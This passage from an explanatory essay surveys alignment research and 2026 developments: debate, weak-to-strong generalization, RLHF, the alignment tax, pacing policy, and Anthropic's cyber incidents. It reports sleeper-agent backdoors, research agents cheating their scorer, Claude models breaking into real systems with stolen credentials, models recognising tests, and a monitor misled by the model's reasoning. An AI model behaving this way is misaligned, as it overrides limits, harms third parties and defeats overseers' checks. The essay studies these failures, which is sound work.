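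These results depended on limiting the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. But the limit also kept critics from explaining complicated errors. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, critics learned to win with spurious objections. Debate training was also slower, partly because half of each batch went to training the critic, so debate had its own alignment tax.

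Whether people judge debates as AI models do is less clear. This matters because a critic who finds a flaw achieves nothing if the judge doesn't recognise it. An early study, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better than either the assistant or people on their own. Two human studies in *Confirmation bias* (2025) found no overall advantage from the oversight aids they tried. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), each person judged only one debate, so that earlier debates could not influence the verdict. Debate led people to correct their judgements but did not do the same for weaker AI models. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) tested whether deliberate rhetorical tricks give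 one side an advantage with human judges, and concluded that cognitive biases compromise debate.

### Extrapolating from a weak teacher

A 2020 account of the tree by Koch rated extrapolation the least hopeful way of going beyond a teacher. Three years later, an OpenAI team found that it worked surprisingly well on some tasks. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, had a weak model label examples, trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included, and checked whether the student outperformed its supervisor. They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

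(student − weak supervisor) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak supervisor)

Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72%, and the same strong model trained on correct labels 80%. The student has recovered (72 − 60) / (80 − 60), or 60% of the gap. A score of 0% means the student did no better than its supervisor, and 100% means it did as well as the model trained on correct labels. The 45% in the debate experiment is measured from the accuracy of the model trained without a critic. Measured from the weak judge's own accuracy of 66.7%, training recovered about 56% of the gap without a critic and 76% with one.

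Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, and students beat their supervisors in almost every test. On 22 language benchmarks, a student with the weakest supervisor and the largest size advantage typically recovered about 25% of the performance gap. This rose to nearly 80% when training also rewarded the student for keeping its own confident answers where they differed from the labels. Students usually recovered only about 10% when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, a task that developers use in RLHF.

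The method rests on the hope that a strong model already understands the task and needs only a hint about which task it is. But the model may instead learn to predict its supervisor's mistakes, like the AI in ARC's vault that reports what a person watching the camera would say. Burns and colleagues saw signs of this, since students often improved early in training and then got worse as they picked up the supervisor's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical paper, likewise concluded that the strong model should avoid too much training on weak labels, and that the weak model's quality is one of the main limits.

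They also tried a chain of models, each training one slightly larger than itself, which resembles the rounds of amplification. The chain helped on chess puzzles, but only slightly on language tasks and not at all on predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

In 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used AI agents to search for better methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, they gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 two small open models, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap on a chat task. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the agents' best method also recovered 94% on maths and 47% on coding, though it had not been developed on either. The second-best method worked on maths but made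 coding performance worse.

The agents also cheated in ways nobody on the team had predicted. One ignored the weak teacher and picked the most common answer to a maths problem, which was usually right. Agents extracted correct labels by changing a single answer and checking whether the score went up. Anthropic disqualified the cheating entries it detected. When the team tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was half a point, too small to distinguish from noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they applied the method badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit quirks of particular models and datasets.

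This is some evidence for Christiano's reported hope that AI will solve the problem, but the task suits AI unusually well because every idea received a numerical score and people could check afterwards how the agents had achieved it.

### Inner alignment

To test a remedy for inner misalignment, researchers need a model whose hidden aim they know, so they usually plant the aim themselves. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well until a trigger appeared. For example, a model would write code with security holes when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Neither standard safety training nor adversarial training removed the behaviour, and adversarial training could teach a model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model would then have looked safer to a tester who didn't know the trigger. The experiment shows that such behaviour can survive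 safety training, but not how often ordinary training produces it.

Transparency has done better. In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the systems that score AI answers, then challenged four teams to discover its objective. The three teams that could examine the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. This supports including transparency on Christiano's slide, although the training data also gave the teams clues. Anthropic has since developed introspection adapters, which train a model to report behaviours it picked up in earlier training. The adapters also work on models trained in very different ways.

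Another approach is to choose training that carries over to new situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' own misbehaviour then fell to about zero on a test that put them in fictional dilemmas. Training on cases that closely resembled the test also improved the test score, but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026, however, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow contexts. Both findings can be true if what a model learns depends heavily on the kind of training. Given both, a good score on one test is weak evidence of how a model will behave in other situations.

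A change of setting alone can make AI systems behave worse. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that training a plain chat model often fails to change its behaviour as intended when it works as an agent with tools. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents. This supports Critch and Krueger's objection that aligning one AI with one person is not enough.

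AI agents have also begun to search for better alignment training methods. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), they worked on ten known alignment failures. On deception, their best method beat the ideas of experienced human researchers and still worked on a model 4.5 times larger. The study did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, which is how developers build agents.

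Verification, the third remedy on the slide, seems to have no comparable experiment. Researchers can prove narrow facts about small networks, for instance that a slight change to an image won't change the label the network assigns it. Proving that a large language model reliably pursues its objective would first require a mathematical definition of pursuing it.

### Stand-ins for human supervisors

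In most of these experiments, a small AI model stands in for a person and a larger one for a superhuman AI. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons the real problem may be harder. Their strong models had learned from text by people who could already do the tasks, so the right answers may have been unusually easy to draw out. Future AI will also probably have learned a lot about how people think, so it may copy a human supervisor's errors more easily than today's models copy a small model's.

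The debaters were also mostly models that developers had trained to be honest. Khan and colleagues said it was unclear whether debate would work on deceptive models.

Known answers also make the methods look better by letting researchers choose when to stop training. On the language tasks, Burns and colleagues could have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap by using the correct labels to stop at the best moment. A developer whose AI does work that nobody can check has no such labels and can't tell when accuracy has started to fall. For this reason, Kenton and colleagues cared more that debate kept accuracy steady than that it raised peak accuracy by two points.

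## Deployed systems and the alignment tax in practice

### From human ratings to products

Learning from a teacher's feedback is the branch of Christiano's tree that developers have adopted most widely. In 2017, he and several colleagues used RLHF to train simple simulated robots and agents that play Atari games. OpenAI researchers later used it to train models that summarise text, and by 2022 they were using it to train models on requests from the company's customers.

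*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which Christiano co-authored, described a family of models called InstructGPT. A team of 40 contractors first wrote sample answers to about 13,000 prompts, and GPT-3 was trained to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked competing answers to 33,000 prompts, and a second model was trained to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 was trained further on 31,000 prompts, with the second model, rather than people, scoring its answers.

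OpenAI's researchers wrote the contractors' instructions, and the contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. InstructGPT therefore learned the preferences of a small group rather than of people in general. It also became better at following harmful instructions, and when prompted for something toxic, it gave much more toxic answers than GPT-3 did. This fits Christiano's narrow definition of alignment, under which an AI can be aligned with an operator who wants something harmful.

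By 2026, developers still used human ratings, but many rewards came from automatic checks, such as whether a maths answer was correct. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu et al., 2025) recounts how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based rewards to teach its model R1 to reason, then trained it again for helpfulness and harmlessness. Anthropic trains Claude on tasks in simulated websites and applications, and on exercises meant to improve its alignment. An automatic check lets a model surpass its human teachers, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo, but it also rewards anything else that passes, including cheating.

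### How the tax became a test score

Christiano's alignment tax covered every disadvantage of insisting on alignment. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues studied one part of it, whether an aligned model performs worse than a raw one. They gave Anthropic's models a prompt containing 14 fictional conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant, then compared test scores with and without it. On two coding tests, the prompt lowered the scores of small models but raised those of the models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). On Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of all sizes. Askell and colleagues cautioned that more intensive alignment methods might reduce performance more than a prompt does.

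InstructGPT used a more intensive method, and it did worse than GPT-3 on several public tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French to English. Ouyang and colleagues called this an alignment tax. They reduced it by continuing to train the model on ordinary text alongside the contractors' preferences. The model then improved on every affected test and beat GPT-3 on one of them, HellaSwag, which tests common sense. It still did worse than GPT-3 on translation and two reading tests.

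"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" also reports how much computing power was used. Training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a machine that does a quadrillion calculations a second). The two stages of training for the largest InstructGPT took 4.9 and 60, which adds (4.9 + 60) / 3,640, or about 1.8%, not counting the contractors' pay or any experimental runs.

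Later researchers mostly kept only the test scores. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax with a formula:

alignment tax = test score before safety training − test score after it

By this formula, a company that spent a year and $100 million on safety training would have an alignment tax of zero if its model's score stayed the same. In Christiano's sense, the tax would be the year and the $100 million. *SAVeR²* (2026) applies the same idea as the formula to reasoning ability but counts an improvement as zero tax. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training "inevitably" causes, which excludes the gains that Askell and colleagues found.

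### Recent measurements

Some of the largest reported losses are in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. Huang and colleagues trained an open reasoning model, s1.1-32B, to refuse harmful requests, using 1,000 examples of either abrupt refusals or refusals that followed long reasoning.

| Stage of training | Average score on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers |
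|---|---|---|
| Before learning to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After learning to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on abrupt refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Or trained on reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

Learning to reason made the model more capable and much more willing to help with harmful requests. Training it on abrupt refusals almost eliminated harmful answers but left it worse at reasoning than before it learned to reason. Training it on reasoned refusals halved harmful answers and lowered its reasoning score by only 7 points. On another model, LIMO32B, reasoned refusals lowered the score on a science test by 8 points and did not reduce harmful answers. The safety training took 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so the alignment tax was negligible in computing power but as much as half of the model's reasoning score.

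These figures measure the tax for teaching a model to refuse, which is different from the tax for intent alignment. One request that Huang and colleagues treated as harmful was for a Spanish swear word, and a model that supplies the word is doing what its user wants. Their training method was also simple. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes gentler methods, such as freezing the parts of a network that matter most for reasoning. According to the 2025 survey, such methods help, but a slight loss remains.

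A single average can also hide which tasks got worse. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), preference training lowered a small system's score by 0.55 points on extracting information, which was too little to detect, by 3.52 on producing structured data, and by 30.16 on a routing task. The average drop was 11.4 points, which is not close to any of the three. A customer who needs only extraction would lose almost nothing, but the system would no longer be useful to one who needs routing. The amount of relevant training data did not explain the pattern, because the structured-data task had direct examples and still got worse, while extraction had none and barely changed.

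Test scores don't include running costs. To keep a model's written reasoning readable to monitors, a developer may have to avoid training that would make the reasoning shorter or more effective but impossible to follow. The monitor is usually another AI. If it costs a tenth as much to run as the model it monitors, it adds 10% to the running costs and leaves the test score unchanged. Safety filters can also block legitimate work. Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks block legitimate security exercises, so testers switch them off.

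### When alignment pays for itself

Alignment training has also made products more valuable. Contractors who compared the models' answers preferred those of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and preferred the full-size InstructGPT to GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that spending more on alignment would improve the product more cheaply than training a larger model.

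Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that RLHF made Anthropic's small models worse on standard tests. The 13-billion and 52-billion-parameter models did better after RLHF when the prompt contained no examples, and equally well when it did. RLHF also modestly improved large models that Anthropic had already trained to program, though a well-written prompt improved them slightly more. Where RLHF improved performance, the measured tax was negative. Bai and colleagues called such gains "alignment bonuses" and saw little reason to deploy a model without alignment training.

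Huang and colleagues probably found a heavy tax because they trained only for refusals, while Bai and colleagues also trained for helpfulness. Model size does not explain the result, since Huang and colleagues' models had 32 billion parameters. Bai and colleagues found that helpfulness and harmlessness conflict. A model trained to judge only one did worse than chance at judging the other.

The commercial bonus for alignment covers only behavior that customers can see. They pay for an assistant that follows instructions, so developers already have a reason to train one. But customers can't see whether a model would behave well in a situation nobody has tested, and a model that merely looks aligned sells just as well. Someone still has to be willing to fund work on that part of alignment.

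### Whether developers pay

A company that promises to pause on its own is promising to accept the alignment tax whatever its rivals do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, cited that decision in November when it organised a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies explained in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) why such promises are hard to keep. They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself.

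Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve AI's capabilities more slowly so that work on its risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the industry.

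Under his plan, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. If the company would otherwise produce such a model every 180 days, a 90-day wait would stretch that to 270 days, a tax of 50% in time. A company that waited alone would soon fall behind, but it would keep its place if an agreement made all its rivals wait too. Christiano had this kind of agreement in mind in 2019 when he wrote of paying the tax through policy.

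Amodei also thinks competition can push companies to accept the alignment tax. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and writes that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission, but he considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

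Critics see self-interest in these proposals. According to Axios, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to its own advantage. Large companies can afford safety rules more easily than small ones. A compliance cost of $50 million would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion, but half of revenue for one that earns $100 million. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic.

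Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised a different objection. He agreed that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous and that regulation can change that pressure, but he did not want the industry to regulate itself. When Amodei proposed to slow everyone down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public.

Exempting small developers would answer much of the first objection, and having governments rather than companies set the pace would answer the second. Neither objection shows that a company could slow down alone and remain competitive.

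### Christiano's call to slow down

Christiano took on a formal role in this dispute in September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit and its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He said the numbers expressed his beliefs and did not come from a precise or stable model.

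His reasons were that AI may soon automate AI research, and that agents trained to seek reward may undermine human control. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. He thought governments would have to coordinate but developers could do a lot on their own, including slowing down.

By mid-November, he had told Patel that the risk of an AI takeover within a year was closer to 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if companies raced ahead without precautions. He saw perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. These figures are not comparable with his 2019 guess that misalignment makes the future about 10% worse, which measured lost value over the whole future, but they suggest much more urgency.

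Speaking as a private citizen, he also wanted companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect them from theft. "I think they should stop that right now," he said in Constantin's (2026) report, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. He said "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently broken into both OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems, with enough access to take most of their work on algorithms. Security is therefore a condition for accepting the alignment tax, because delaying a dangerous model is of little use if a rival can build the same system with stolen methods.

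Christiano thought the security work would take at least months, possibly six to twelve, and admitted that few people share his view. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that month, he described slowing down as "not training GPT-7" while developers build better safeguards, according to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026). In 2019 he had worked on reducing the alignment tax and left it to others to campaign for paying it, but he now does both.

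### Intent or competence

In September 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. Each model was doing a security exercise that required it to retrieve hidden data from a practice machine. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

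In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials stolen from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise included it, partly because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An unreleased research model tested its surroundings at length, wrongly concluded that it was inside a replica of the whole internet, and stopped its attack when it realised the mistake.

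Anthropic first explained the incidents in July, writing that Claude had treated the real systems as part of the exercise. That would make them a failure of competence, an honest mistake like that of Christiano's apple-buying assistant. By September, the company had decided that the models were misaligned, because they had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued the task even when this could cause harm.

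Anthropic changed its mind partly because of experiments in which it re-ran the models from points in the original record with edited evidence. When Anthropic made the signs of a real network clearer, Mythos 5 was more likely to mention possible harm, but it acted much as before and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system, so lack of ability is a poor explanation. Opus 4.7 responded better, going ahead with the attack much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it.

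Opus 4.7's failure therefore belongs largely under competence, since it misjudged what its operator wanted and changed course when it had better information. Mythos 5's failure belongs largely under intent, but the line between intent and competence is less clear here than in the tree, because Mythos 5's false belief was convenient for finishing the task and its motive may have helped produce that belief. The case also weakens Shah's hope that a well-motivated AI will check with people before taking drastic steps, since Opus 4.7 almost never questioned whether it had permission.

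The cause is also hard to place under outer or inner alignment. Anthropic found no single root cause, but it suspects that flawed rewards contributed to the recklessness. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, none of Anthropic's production models attacked, but a version of Opus 4.8 that it had trained to exploit flawed rewards did so in 38% of runs, which suggests an outer alignment problem. But Claude's training sites really were simulated, so a habit of assuming that nothing is real would have caused no trouble until the model reached the real internet. This resembles the inner alignment failure of the agent in Hubinger's maze, which learned to run to the red arrow.

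Proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents, whatever the models' motives. That safeguard did not apply to a separate test, in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

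### Selective disclosure and the missing twin

Most of this evidence comes from developers, who choose what to publish. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A later search of 481 million found no others as severe, but the public can't repeat it. Anthropic has given METR, an independent evaluator, wide access to investigate. A company that searches thoroughly and publishes what it finds may look worse than one that doesn't search.

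Tests before release did not reveal misalignment this severe. When Anthropic later recreated the situation, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about a third. The newer models acted this way only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so their results are weak evidence of what they would do in a real system. Christiano described this problem in Toronto when he said that AI systems can recognise tests and adjust their behaviour.

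Readable reasoning did not solve the problem either. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the monitor's input included the model's reasoning, which described everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

Measuring Christiano's alignment tax would require two systems from the same developer with the same budget, one aligned and one not. Raw GPT-3 is a poor substitute for the unaligned system because nobody had trained it to be a useful assistant. The models that Bai and colleagues trained only for helpfulness come closer, and attackers could get harmful answers from them far more easily, but they too had gone through much of the same alignment training. The revenue that Amodei says Anthropic gave up is just as hard to check, since nobody can observe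 what the company would have earned otherwise. The aligned system is also missing, since Anthropic judged Mythos 5's behaviour misaligned even after putting it through alignment training.
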